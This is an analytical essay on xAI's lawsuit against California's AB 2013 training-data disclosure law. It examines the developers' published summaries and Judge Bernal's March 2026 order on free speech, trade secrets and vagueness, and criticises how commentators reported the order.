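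A developer can be much more specific when it has less to hide or less data to search. The software company Databricks offers an image generator called ImageAI, and its *California AB 2013 Disclosure* summarises the training data in a short table. Databricks trained the system on about 550 million images licensed from Shutterstock, owned by contributors who had joined Shutterstock's data licensing programme. It reports that the data includes copyrighted material but no personal information. The second answer is surprising, because a stock-photo library presumably includes many recognisable people. Databricks also gives no dates for the collection or first use of the data. Still, it had little to lose by naming the owner, since it had only one supplier and had licensed the images. xAI would have more to lose if, as it argues, its advantage lies in a mixture of sources that competitors haven't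 found.

QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, falls between the two. Its *How was your training data acquired?* says that it downloaded public datasets from websites that host training data for academic and industry teams, but doesn't name them. It also says that QuillBot's own models and other companies' models generated its synthetic data. The xAI and OpenAI summaries don't say whose models generated their synthetic data, which rivals and some customers would probably like to know.

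### What readers can learn from the summaries

The summaries would give very little help to a consumer choosing between ChatGPT and Grok for health questions, the kind of comparison Irwin had in mind. Neither company discloses in its summary whether it trained on medical journals or how much of its data is in English. The most practical advice in OpenAI's summary is that users can keep their content out of training and ask to have some personal information removed from ChatGPT's answers. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to tell users about either option.

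An illustrator can't find out whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. Popular AI suggested that a summary may still give the illustrator a dataset source and a collection period to check. This is true for the Databricks system, where a photographer who sells through Shutterstock can check whether they joined the licensing programme. For Grok, the source is the public internet and the period is when xAI collected the data, not when people made the works, so a drawing from 2015 could be in the training data for any Grok model. The original Grok can't have trained on a drawing first posted in 2025, but the illustrator could have worked that out from the model's release date.

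Copyright plaintiffs face the same problem with higher stakes. They have to allege that a developer copied their own works, and a statement that some data "may be protected by copyright" doesn't identify any. xAI says it has the necessary rights to its data, "including because certain datasets were purchased or licensed". The word "including" leaves room for data that xAI neither bought nor licensed. For that data, xAI may be relying on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and a court could reject that argument.

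Plaintiffs have so far learned much more from lawsuits than from the summaries. Johnston noted that Anthropic's summary does not specifically mention the pirated book collections exposed in the litigation that led to its $1.5 billion settlement. Nor does it clearly cover the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, unless an outside supplier did that work. During a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand details, usually under a court order that keeps them confidential. xAI's motion cites such an order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* as evidence that training-data information is a trade secret. A public summary is therefore most useful before anyone sues, when an author is deciding whether there is a case, but vague summaries help least at that stage.

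A summary could be useful later if documents produced in a lawsuit contradict it, because the plaintiff can then quote it against the developer. That risk probably explains some of the "may" and "incidentally" in the summaries, since a plaintiff could also quote a firm "yes" on copyrighted material in a complaint. OpenAI has also resisted a more useful duty. On 8 December 2025, its copyright counsel Mark Gray told a California legislative panel that developers shouldn't have to tell copyright holders whether a training set includes their works, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

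Johnston's assessment of the summaries is the most detailed one published, and it is harsh. He thinks Anthropic's summary falls short of the spirit of AB 2013 and probably of its minimum requirements, though it may be the best of the three. The missing dates and the implausible size support this criticism well. His claim that Claude wrote the whole document is weaker and matters less. It rests partly on Pangram, a detector whose maker says it wrongly flags human writing once in 10,000 cases. Johnston took that to mean a 99.99 percent chance that AI wrote this text, but that probability also depends on how common AI-written documents of this kind are.

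He also thought the file's title, which begins with "[DRAFT] ACP", was a sign of carelessness, and he guessed that "ACP" stood for a software protocol. Lawyers commonly use it to mean "attorney-client privilege". If it means that here, someone on a legal team probably handled the draft, regardless of who or what wrote it.

Goodwin was more sympathetic. It read the general wording as an attempt to address each topic without revealing trade secrets, and expected other developers to model their summaries on these two. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) also expected broad descriptions to become the normal way to comply. Both were predicting what companies would do, and no court had ruled on whether such descriptions satisfied the law.

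### A January forecast of the case

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), which the Institute for Law & AI published in January, was the fullest commentary before the ruling. It centred on what the state accepts as a sufficient summary. Sokhansanj argued that if the Attorney General accepts summaries like OpenAI's, xAI can hardly claim that the law forces it to reveal secrets. xAI would have to show that its own summary must differ in some way that is more burdensome. xAI's precautionary summary makes this argument stronger than he realised. xAI said it had addressed the law without disclosing any trade secrets, so its property claim depends on California demanding more.

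He saw one feature of AB 2013 that could help xAI, which is that the law covers models released before it existed. Whether disclosure of a trade secret counts as a taking depends largely on what the owner could reasonably expect when it developed the information.

Short, general summaries help California much less on free speech. If a general 260-word summary satisfies the law, the state will struggle to show that the law gives consumers any useful information, as the Central Hudson test requires. If the law demands more detail, the trade-secret problem returns. Sokhansanj observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had published "without apparent difficulty", but that may be because they left so much out.

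He was sceptical of xAI's main speech arguments. It was not obvious to him that exempting security and defence systems discriminated by viewpoint or content. xAI had also tied the law to the political dispute over bias in AI, and he replied that none of the law's disclosure topics concerns bias. He thought xAI's proposal to limit Zauderer to disclosures that prevent deception was meant for the appeals courts or even the Supreme Court.

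Sokhansanj's overall judgement that the claims faced "significant hurdles" held up in March, when Bernal refused the injunction. Sokhansanj also correctly expected the case to move to higher courts and similar challenges to follow. xAI appealed, and on 9 April it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, according to an editor's note on an article by Simpson (2026) for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Sokhansanj wrote as though the choice lay between Zauderer and something close to strict scrutiny, and he did not discuss Central Hudson, the middle test that Bernal chose. xAI lost even though Bernal was already leaning towards the narrow reading of Zauderer that Sokhansanj had expected the company to save for the appeals courts.

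## The March order on free speech and how commentators read it

Bernal denied the injunction on Wednesday 4 March 2026, nine days after the hearing. Some accounts, including those by Loring, Insurance Journal (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), wrongly give 5 March. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) is time-stamped 23:28 GMT on 4 March, mid-afternoon in California. The legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) also dates the order 4 March.

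California had argued that xAI could not sue. According to PPC Land, Bernal disagreed because xAI had posted only a limited summary and clearly did not want to disclose more, while the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. Its right to sue was the only point xAI won outright. Its free-speech claim came closer to succeeding than its property and vagueness claims.

### A presumption in xAI's favour

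Bernal first asked whether AB 2013 dictates the content of speech. He relied on Koh's distinction in *Stolfi* between reporting to the government and addressing the public. According to PPC Land, he found that AB 2013 makes developers address the public, so it gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

California therefore started in a weaker position than Oregon had, and its defence depended on showing that the summaries are commercial speech.

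### Why Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech

Judges often identify commercial speech using three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about mailing contraceptive advertisements. They ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A training-data summary clearly meets only the second condition. OpenAI's summary is plainly not an advertisement, and xAI says it has no economic motive to publish a summary.

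Bernal treated the three questions as guideposts that don't settle the matter outside advertising, and looked at what the summaries do. He noted that the Ninth Circuit had allowed compelled disclosures that informed the parties to "actual or potential" commercial transactions about those transactions. "That is precisely what A.B. 2013 does," he wrote in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. People can use the information to decide whether to choose xAI's model, or rely on its output, over the other options on the market.

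The judge was right not to let the economic-motive question decide the case. A drug company has no economic motive to list side effects, and if that made the list non-commercial, most product warnings would face strict scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit that supports California in the appeal, makes this point in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). It cites a footnote in *Stolfi*, where Koh wrote that courts commonly treat product disclosures as commercial even when they run directly against the seller's interest.

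The rest of Bernal's reasoning stretches the precedents. In *X Corp.*, Smith had read the earlier cases as being about the terms of an actual or possible deal, and the dates when a developer collected its data are not terms of any deal. Bernal also counted information that helps people decide whether to rely on a model's output, but someone who reads a Grok answer forwarded by a friend may rely on it without ever dealing with xAI.

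Koh's opinion supports Bernal better, but it doesn't quite fit AB 2013 either. She described drug-price reports as "product-specific economic information". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes the full phrase when explaining the law, but replaces "economic" with an ellipsis when applying it to AB 2013. That word matters because the Ninth Circuit would have to extend *Stolfi* a little to cover product facts that aren't economic.

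xAI may have made that extension easier. At the February hearing its lawyers compared training data to ingredients while arguing that the data are trade secrets. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that xAI "cannot have it both ways", because courts treat ingredient lists as commercial speech. xAI can have it both ways to some extent. A food company has to print its ingredients and may still keep its recipe secret. The comparison helps California on free speech, but on property it only raises the question of whether a training-data summary is more like the label or the recipe.

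### The claim that California was targeting bias

xAI's main answer was that AB 2013 has a political purpose. It argued that the law makes developers disclose their sources so that California can identify data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It also argued that the state was indirectly trying to influence the views that Grok expresses by targeting the data that goes into it. If that were right, the summaries would look much more like the reports on hate speech and misinformation in *X Corp.*

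Bernal rejected the argument because the phrase about bias came from the California Labor Federation, a union body that had used it in supporting the bill. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that xAI had taken the phrase from a Senate floor analysis, a staff document that summarises a bill and the arguments about it. Bernal wrote that no legislator had said it and that nothing like it appears in the statute. He found no sign in the text of any plan to regulate or censor models because of their training data.

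He gave an example of an ordinary use for a summary. A consumer might want to know whether a developer trained a model on certain medical or scientific data, to judge whether it is reliable enough for their purposes. He wrote that there is "nothing political" about that.

Bernal was right about the text, since none of the twelve topics mentions bias. He did use the legislative record when it supported the state, citing the legislature's stated goal of letting Californians make informed decisions about AI systems. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because the legislature's own statement is better evidence of a law's purpose than a supporter's slogan.

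He also conceded that some people might use the summaries to choose or avoid models for political reasons. He called this one of many ways to evaluate a model and said consumers are entitled to use it. The concession brings him close to Smith's hypothetical law on managers' political affiliations, but a summary is also useful to someone with no interest in politics, such as Bernal's consumer with a medical question.

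Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology notes that Bernal distinguished *X Corp.* from this case. The group's own explanation is that AB 587 made platforms restate their practices in categories California chose, and so take an implicit position on each one. AB 2013 prescribes topics but leaves the wording to the developer.

The distinction is weaker for purpose and data cleaning, the two topics that come closest to asking developers for their reasons, and xAI singles out both on appeal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology considers developers' reasons for cleaning data uncontroversial. Those reasons would be controversial if a developer removed news sites it considered propaganda, but whether xAI does anything like that is a question of fact.

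### Why Bernal set Zauderer aside

Once Bernal had classified the summaries as commercial speech, he had to choose between the lenient Zauderer test and the Central Hudson test. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the required speech purely factual, noncontroversial and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Those findings would satisfy nearly all of the Zauderer test. California would then only have to show a reasonable relation to a substantial interest, which is the easiest requirement to meet.

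He nonetheless applied Central Hudson, because the Supreme Court had made only "limited use" of Zauderer outside rules on misleading advertisements. He cited *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), in which the justices noted that they had applied Central Hudson in an earlier case about advertising that was not misleading. What decided the question for him was that AB 2013 was, in his view, "even further afield" from the setting in which Zauderer arose.

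*Milavetz* only partly supports this. A law firm challenged a federal rule requiring its advertisements to state that it helps people file for bankruptcy. The justices tied the rule to misleading advertising, as Bernal's reading requires, but they applied Zauderer and upheld the rule. The earlier case they cited, *In re R.M.J.* (1982), concerned Missouri's limits on the words lawyers could use to advertise. Those limits restricted speech, so the case is little help in deciding which test suits a law that compels speech.

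In this part of the order, Bernal wrote that the "Plaintiff", meaning xAI, contended that Zauderer was the appropriate standard. This is puzzling because Zauderer is the test most likely to save the law xAI is challenging. Sokhansanj had described xAI's complaint as an attempt to narrow Zauderer, and on appeal xAI argues that the test doesn't apply. Bernal may have been referring to a fallback argument that AB 2013 fails even this lenient test, or he may have written "Plaintiff" where he meant the state.

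The sentence probably misled PPC Land, which reported that Bernal chose Central Hudson over "the stricter Zauderer test xAI had urged". That reverses the two tests. PPC Land also reported that California had argued for Central Hudson. If so, Bernal may have given Zauderer only a paragraph because the state had not pressed for it.

### Whether this fits the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decisions

Bernal's reason for setting *Zauderer* aside is hard to reconcile with *CTIA* and *American Beverage*. The Ninth Circuit declined in both cases to limit the test to preventing deception, and in *CTIA*, the Berkeley phone case, it said it addressed the question "squarely". A trial judge in California has to follow those rulings unless a later Supreme Court decision clearly conflicts with them. It isn't enough that the justices have so far used the test in only one setting.

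No later decision obviously conflicts with applying the *Zauderer* test beyond misleading advertisements, and the closest candidate, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), favors the wider use. When the Supreme Court sent the Texas and Florida social media laws back to the lower courts, it told them to ask whether the disclosure requirements unduly burden expression, and cited *Zauderer* for that question. Neither law was aimed at misleading advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology treats this as proof that the Court has used the test more widely. That reads a lot into a citation in a set of instructions, but the citation certainly doesn't support a narrower test.

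In *American Beverage*, the judges went on to heightened scrutiny only after finding that San Francisco's warning failed the *Zauderer* test because of its size. Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 met that test, so he did not have the same reason to go on to heightened scrutiny.

*Stolfi* supports a better defence of Bernal's ruling. He could have followed Koh's method and started with the stricter test, *Central Hudson*. If xAI could not show that it would probably win under that test, it could not have done so under *Zauderer*. That would have justified the denial without any ruling on how far *Zauderer* reaches. The result is therefore sound on this point, though his explanation for it is probably wrong.

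Bernal's choice of the harder test still put California at a disadvantage. Without it, he would not have recognised a "distinct possibility" of xAI winning, because his own inclination would have left the company very little to argue under Zauderer.

The lenient test has support from a free-speech organisation as well as from regulators. The Knight Institute at Columbia University argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a "relaxed standard of review" for laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. It considers such laws useful to the people who receive the speech. Its position doesn't prove that AB 2013 is constitutional, but it shows that people committed to free speech can take either side of this dispute.

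### What Bernal left for later evidence

Bernal applied the Central Hudson test and first addressed xAI's argument that it was "far from clear" how the information would have any value to consumers. He replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model by reading about its training data.

xAI had overreached. Because it attacked the summaries as worthless to everyone, Bernal could answer with a single plausible consumer. He was more receptive to a modest version of the same argument. Litigation might yet demonstrate, he wrote, the "limited utility of high-level dataset summaries for important consumer decisionmaking". It might also show that the state had demanded more than it needed.

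Bernal also left open whether California has a substantial interest in the law. He repeated the rule that consumer curiosity is generally not a substantial interest. He added that litigation may show that the state's interests go beyond transparency for its own sake, but "it simply remains to be seen".

Neither side had much evidence to offer on these questions in March. xAI could now commission a survey that shows people several summaries and asks whether reading them would change which chatbot they use. California could call hospital or school purchasing staff to testify that they compare training data before signing a contract. The state may find evidence about business buyers more easily, because those buyers have more money at stake and more patience for documentation. But xAI's speech claim is as-applied, so the company can try to limit the inquiry to Grok and its users.

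On whether the law goes too far, xAI can avoid the drug makers' mistake in *Stolfi* by proposing narrower disclosures, such as:

- a report to a state agency that withholds trade secrets, as in Oregon;
- a shorter list of topics, without the two about purpose;
- a duty that covers only models released after the law passed.

California could answer that requiring only a "high-level summary" is already narrow, and that OpenAI believes it complied with a very short one.

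Bernal's handling of the burden of proof is also open to challenge. He found the information before him "insufficient" to conclude that xAI was likely to win, and counted that against xAI. Yet in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a religious freedom case, the Supreme Court held that the party with the burden of proof on an issue at trial also bears it on a motion for a preliminary injunction. At trial, California would have to justify the law. xAI could therefore argue that if nobody could yet tell whether AB 2013 is more extensive than necessary, the state had not met its burden and should have lost the motion. The best reply is that Koh accepted common sense in place of evidence when she upheld Oregon's law, and that common sense supports California too. But Bernal relied on common sense only to answer xAI's claim that the summaries are worthless, and left open whether the law is more extensive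 than necessary.

### Headlines that overstate California's win

The Volokh Conspiracy's post of 10 March is mostly long extracts from the order, with a few introductory sentences. Those sentences repeat the headline's overstatement, and one describes Bernal as holding that the law is "likely constitutional". The extracts include the "distinct possibility" passage, so a careful reader can correct that impression.

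The post covers commercial speech, bias, the choice of test and vagueness, but leaves out Bernal's ruling on property, his starting presumption of strict scrutiny and his treatment of *X Corp.* Readers who don't know about the presumption will find it difficult to see why he spent so long on whether the speech is commercial. The post doesn't argue that he was right or wrong, so it would be wrong to cite it as a law professor's endorsement of AB 2013.

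Others went further. Fisher Phillips used the word "upholds" in its title, *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* has the most serious error. It says Bernal held that AB 2013 "survives" Central Hudson because its means are no more extensive than necessary, but he left that question for later.

Some brief accounts of the order were accurate. Insurance Journal reported that xAI "had not yet shown" it was likely to prove its case. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, also described the denial correctly. California's Department of Justice called the order a "key win", which is fair because the state may enforce the law while the case continues.

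### Why it matters which test Bernal applied

Loring wrote that Bernal "applied the Zauderer framework" and that, under this analysis, the disclosures are probably commercial speech subject to intermediate scrutiny. These claims conflict, because intermediate scrutiny is the Central Hudson test, and a law reviewed under Zauderer doesn't have to meet it. Bernal's wording makes clear which test he used.

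The mistake may come from Sokhansanj's January forecast, which left out Central Hudson. Loring's account quotes nearly the same phrase as the forecast about "purely factual and non-controversial information", lists the same two limits that xAI proposed, and mentions the same litigation over tobacco warnings.

Loring's account leaves out a gain for xAI. He wrote that narrowing Zauderer would threaten disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law if a court accepted the argument, but Bernal had already accepted much of it. Although Bernal didn't say that Zauderer covers only deceptive advertising, he declined to apply it largely because AB 2013 is so far from that setting, and companies can quote that reasoning when they challenge other disclosure laws.

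The difference between Zauderer and Central Hudson matters in practice to legislators. If another state copied AB 2013 and also required developers to name their ten largest sources of training data, the state's lawyers would argue under Zauderer that the list is plain fact, relates to what consumers want to know, and is not much of a burden to provide. They would probably win early. Under Central Hudson, a developer could ask why the state needs ten names when three might do, or why categories such as "news sites" would not inform consumers just as well. The state would need an answer, preferably supported by evidence from before the law passed.

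A legislator who relied on Loring would have little reason to gather that evidence. One who relied on PPC Land's reversed labels might conclude that Bernal had spared California a tougher test, and so overestimate how safe such laws are. Neither would expect a lawsuit to go on for years over whether a disclosure was longer than necessary. As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, Central Hudson lets a judge find that a law demands too much even where the state may require some disclosure.

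### How searching the review was

In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold published the most careful reading of the order. They describe the sequence of tests correctly, but they say xAI sued in the Northern District of California, when it sued in the Central District. They conclude that Bernal gave AB 2013 "a more searching review than courts have traditionally applied to regulatory disclosure laws".

The comparison with earlier cases supports them. The trial judge in *X Corp.* had applied Zauderer to AB 587, a law about hate speech and misinformation. Bernal applied a more demanding test to a law on a much less contentious subject, the size and sources of datasets. *Stolfi* explains part of the change, because it required him to start from strict scrutiny, but he chose to pass over Zauderer.

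The judge's review was gentler than the name "intermediate scrutiny" suggests. He didn't ask California for a survey or study showing that anyone would use the summaries, and he largely accepted the state's claim that the law is meant to help consumers. Closer review will come later, when both sides have evidence and a judge has to decide whether requiring the summaries to cover twelve topics is too much. If California wins at that stage with ordinary evidence about buyers, it will have spent time and legal fees meeting the test but will keep the law.

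Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that future challenges will be harder to predict if other courts take the same approach. Other courts don't have to, because a trial judge's order doesn't bind other judges. Within the Ninth Circuit, any judge who declines to apply Zauderer for Bernal's reason will have to explain why *CTIA* doesn't require applying it. The appeals court can also affirm the denial on different grounds. If it affirms under Zauderer, California will keep its win and face an easier test for the rest of the case.

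## The March order on trade secrets and vagueness

xAI's property claim came nowhere near as close to succeeding as its free-speech claim. Bernal found that the company had not yet identified a trade secret it stood to lose.

The Fifth Amendment property claim matters to a company that mainly wants to keep its methods from rivals, because free-speech law may do little to protect secrecy for its own sake. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit noted that the drug makers had cited no authority for giving confidentiality any role in the free-speech analysis.

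### When a trade secret is property

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. Federal law has a similar definition. The leading case on whether the government can take such a secret is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The company objected when the agency proposed to disclose some of the data and to use it in judging competitors' applications. The justices held that trade secrets in the data were property, then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected the agency to do with them.

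The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute did not guarantee confidentiality, so the company could not count on it. For the next six years the statute guaranteed confidentiality, and the Supreme Court held that disclosing data from that period could be a taking. Amendments changed the rules from 1 October 1978, and Monsanto could not claim a taking of data it submitted knowing the new terms. Lawyers call the test "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what an owner could fairly expect from the law when it invested.

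Publication can destroy a trade secret completely, whereas a farmer who has to let a pipeline cross a field still has the field. If xAI published the sources of Grok's training data, it could keep training on that data, but it would lose any lead the secrecy gave it and the legal right to stop rivals from using what it had disclosed.

xAI argued that this loss is a taking in itself, or "per se", whatever the company expected and however good the state's reasons. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of nobody who had won with that argument over a trade secret. He also found it an awkward fit, because AB 2013 would extinguish the secret rather than hand it to the state.

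The argument has some judicial support. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, according to Musser's *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). One thought that publication would destroy the property entirely, while the other relied on the Penn Central test, the three-factor test that the Ninth Circuit applied in *Stolfi*.

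A California trial judge can't follow the first of those judges. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the drug makers' case at the Supreme Court, objects that the *Stolfi* court refused to apply the per se rule to trade secrets at all. Unless a higher court changes that, xAI has to win its takings claim under *Penn Central*.

### What xAI had not alleged

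According to PPC Land, Bernal did not reach the Penn Central factors because he was not persuaded that xAI had shown a trade secret. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets. But xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and it argued only in general terms that the differences matter. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned them in distinctive ways. In the Ninth Circuit, trade-secret plaintiffs must describe a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

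The motion has the same weakness. To show why sources matter, xAI described how some developers of legal AI might collect data from less obvious websites, and how "a developer" might assemble a private collection of legal briefs. It didn't say it had done either. The closest it came to a claim about itself was that differences between companies' datasets give xAI its competitive edge, but it didn't identify any of those differences.

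The company was much more specific about security, describing confidentiality agreements, time-limited access to datasets and exercises that simulate a breach. Those measures help prove that xAI tried to keep the information secret, but they don't help prove that its rivals lack the same information.

Bernal may have read the evidence narrowly. Chambers quotes his conclusion that xAI was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled". But xAI had also filed declarations from two witnesses, which judges can consider when deciding on an injunction. The declarations probably would not have changed the result, since the motion cites one of them to support the hypothetical example about legal websites.

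In a Supreme Court brief three weeks after the order, xAI described the "unique combination of training data" behind its models. Bernal had found such an allegation missing, but this one is still only an assertion, no more precise than those he had already read.

### Evidence that could prove a secret

A contract giving xAI exclusive use of a particular archive would be good evidence that the source is valuable and that rivals don't have it. An expert could compare xAI's cleaning methods with published ones, or train two small models on the same data, cleaned in different ways, and measure the difference. xAI might also prove that its mixture is secret even if every source in it is well known. Its motion cites a California federal decision that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

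xAI would find it harder to prove that its datasets are meaningfully larger than its rivals', because those rivals also keep the sizes of theirs secret. It could demand the figures through the court, under an order limiting who may see them, or ask an expert to estimate them.

xAI could file most of this evidence without giving the secret away. Parties can ask a federal judge to seal sensitive documents, and they put a redacted version on the public record. The judge and California's lawyers would see the details, but neither competes with xAI. Judges expect reasons for keeping court records closed, and trade secrets are among the usual ones. xAI's own motion relies on protective orders in other AI lawsuits, so it can hardly argue that secrecy forced it to be vague.

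A harder problem for xAI is showing that the summary would reveal the secret. In Hattingh's example, a developer with a novel rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. The more precisely xAI describes such a secret, the more easily California can reply that a "high-level" summary can leave it out.

xAI would probably have a stronger trade secret claim over the name of an exclusive supplier. AB 2013 requires developers to address the "sources or owners" of their datasets, and even a short summary could include a name. A rival that learned it could contact the supplier immediately. xAI has much less to argue on copyright and personal information. Its motion objects to those topics only to the extent that they require more than a "yes" or "no".

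Loring thinks the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted undermine xAI's case. If similar companies can comply without revealing secrets, he writes, "the burden shifts to xAI" to explain why it is different. But xAI already had that burden because it was asking for the injunction. OpenAI's willingness to publish also doesn't prove anything about what xAI needs to keep secret.

The rivals' summaries are better evidence of how little the law may require, as Sokhansanj argued in January. But Loring goes too far in calling them "AB 2013-compliant", since no court has decided whether they comply.

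### What xAI could have expected in 2023

If xAI proves that it has a secret and that the law would expose it, its property claim will depend largely on its expectations when it invested. Loring thinks the law's reach back to 2022 may help xAI, because developers of earlier systems had no notice of the duty when they invested. The point is sound, but xAI can't use all of it, because it began developing models in March and April 2023 and its claim is only about its own situation.

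Sorting xAI's models by date, as the justices sorted Monsanto's data, narrows the argument further. The argument is strongest for Grok-1, released in November 2023, two months before Irwin introduced the bill. It is weaker for Grok-2, released in August 2024 while the bill was before the legislature, and weakest for Grok-3 and Grok-4, released in 2025 after Newsom had signed the law. xAI could reply that it built the later models partly on data it had collected before the bill existed. But it would have to show which datasets it reused, which again requires the specific evidence that Bernal found missing.

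*Monsanto* could also hurt xAI's case, because xAI says it relied on state and federal laws that protect trade secrets in general. The federal Trade Secrets Act punishes government employees who leak secrets, but the justices said it did not guarantee Monsanto confidentiality. Without an express promise, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that its early data would stay secret. xAI can distinguish the case because Monsanto had given its data to a regulator in order to sell pesticides, whereas xAI had kept its information to itself.

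Hattingh explains that California can reply to this by presenting disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, which companies are free to refuse. He concedes that this reply is considerably weaker for systems released before the law existed, because their developers never had the chance to refuse.

The state also borrowed an argument from *Stolfi*. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned that drug makers work in a highly regulated industry and should expect new disclosure rules. According to xAI's later Supreme Court brief, California told Bernal that although generative AI is new, xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation calls the *Stolfi* reasoning a "bootstrap rationale", because it uses existing regulation to justify more. PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*.

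The reasoning may suit medicines, but it fits AI badly. Few rules applied specifically to generative AI in early 2023, and even a company that expected regulation couldn't have guessed that it would have to publish its suppliers' names. Hattingh argues more persuasively for the state that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and that the law has no long tradition of protecting high-level summaries of training data. This argument works well against a claim about general summaries, but not against a claim about a specific commercial secret.

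The character of the government's action could favour either side. xAI overstates its case when it argues that the law serves no public use because the main beneficiaries are xAI's competitors. Hattingh notes that collection dates can reveal where a model's knowledge is out of date, and that researchers can use information about sources to judge the risk that someone has planted harmful material in the data. But he accepts that a report to regulators might serve some of these purposes. AB 2013, unlike Oregon's drug-price law, also gives companies no way to mark information as a trade secret.

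### Commentary on the trade-secret ruling

Bernal did not decide whether California may force a company to publish a genuine trade secret. The Fisher Phillips headline that the court rejected xAI's "trade secret defense" could easily suggest that he did. The firm's article is more accurate. It quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" and notes that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. It advises companies to document precisely which data and processes they consider secret, and why. That is good advice because he did not rule out such claims.

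"Defense" is also the wrong word, because xAI is the plaintiff and California has not accused it of breaking the law. If the state did sue over xAI's summary, the company could still raise the takings claim as a defense despite the March order.

Bernal's stated reason for ruling against xAI was that it had said too little about its own data, which xAI can fix with evidence. Musser makes a subtler mistake about the ruling. He writes that xAI lost because it had not shown that AB 2013's high-level disclosures threatened any trade secrets. That would mean the problem was how little the law requires, which xAI can't change.

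The Chambers chapter, by three lawyers at Tensegrity Law Group, presents the case as one about trade-secret law and AI. The order supports that reading, because Bernal applied a rule from trade-secret cases. In a typical one, a company accuses a rival or a former employee of stealing a secret, and the accused has to know what it supposedly took. California has taken nothing yet, and what it would take depends on how much the summary must reveal, so a precise description of xAI's secret isn't enough to show what the state would take. The chapter leaves out the expectation test, which would matter most if xAI proved its secret. It correctly says that all three claims remain open.

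### How much detail, and about which data

xAI's vagueness claim also rests on uncertainty about how much the summary must reveal. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, Bernal admitted that the phrase "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone". He thought the "precise list" of topics after it supplied the missing clarity.

The list specifies which topics a summary must cover but not in how much detail, and this was xAI's better argument. According to PPC Land, xAI asked in its complaint whether a developer could give "the Internet" as a source or had to name the Library of Congress and the websites of state and federal courts. Both answers address the first topic on the list, but the list doesn't show which is enough.

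xAI also objected that the statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal replied that the company used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and that it had not alleged that the terms were ambiguous by industry standards. His reply is stronger for "dataset" than for "data point", because developers have to state how many data points they used. If an average web page runs to a thousand tokens, a billion pages contain a trillion tokens, and a developer could report either figure. The statute allows general ranges, but no sensible range covers both. Testimony that engineers count in different ways could revive this part of the claim.

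Another objection was that the words "not limited to" leave developers guessing what else they must include. Bernal relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that a law isn't vague merely because it fails to list factors, and reasoned that a partial list is therefore probably clear enough too. The comparison is imperfect because a list of factors guides someone making a judgment, whereas AB 2013's list sets out what a developer must publish. "Not limited to" suggests that publishing everything on the list might not be enough. Still, a developer that had covered all twelve topics would have a strong argument if the state tried to punish it for omitting a thirteenth.

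The most technical objection concerns a mismatch in the statute, which requires documentation of the data used "to train" a system but a summary of the datasets used in its "development". xAI says developers use far more datasets in development than in training. Suppose a company buys a collection of textbooks, inspects it and rejects it before any model sees it. The collection arguably still played a part in development, and disclosing the rejection could save a rival from spending money on the same collection. The statute counts testing, validating and fine-tuning as training, which reduces the difference between the two terms but doesn't eliminate it. Bernal left the question open until he has evidence of what legislators intended and how the industry uses the two words.

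### Why an as-applied claim needed xAI's own facts

Bernal wrote that xAI had "been clear" that its challenge was only as-applied, but xAI had also made a facial vagueness claim in its January motion. Unless xAI later dropped that claim, Bernal overlooked part of the case.

His reading hurt xAI because an as-applied challenge can't rest on questions that might arise only for some other developer. That ruled out xAI's question about licensed systems. Its example of the rejected textbooks would fail for the same reason unless xAI could identify a dataset of its own that it had used in development but not in training.

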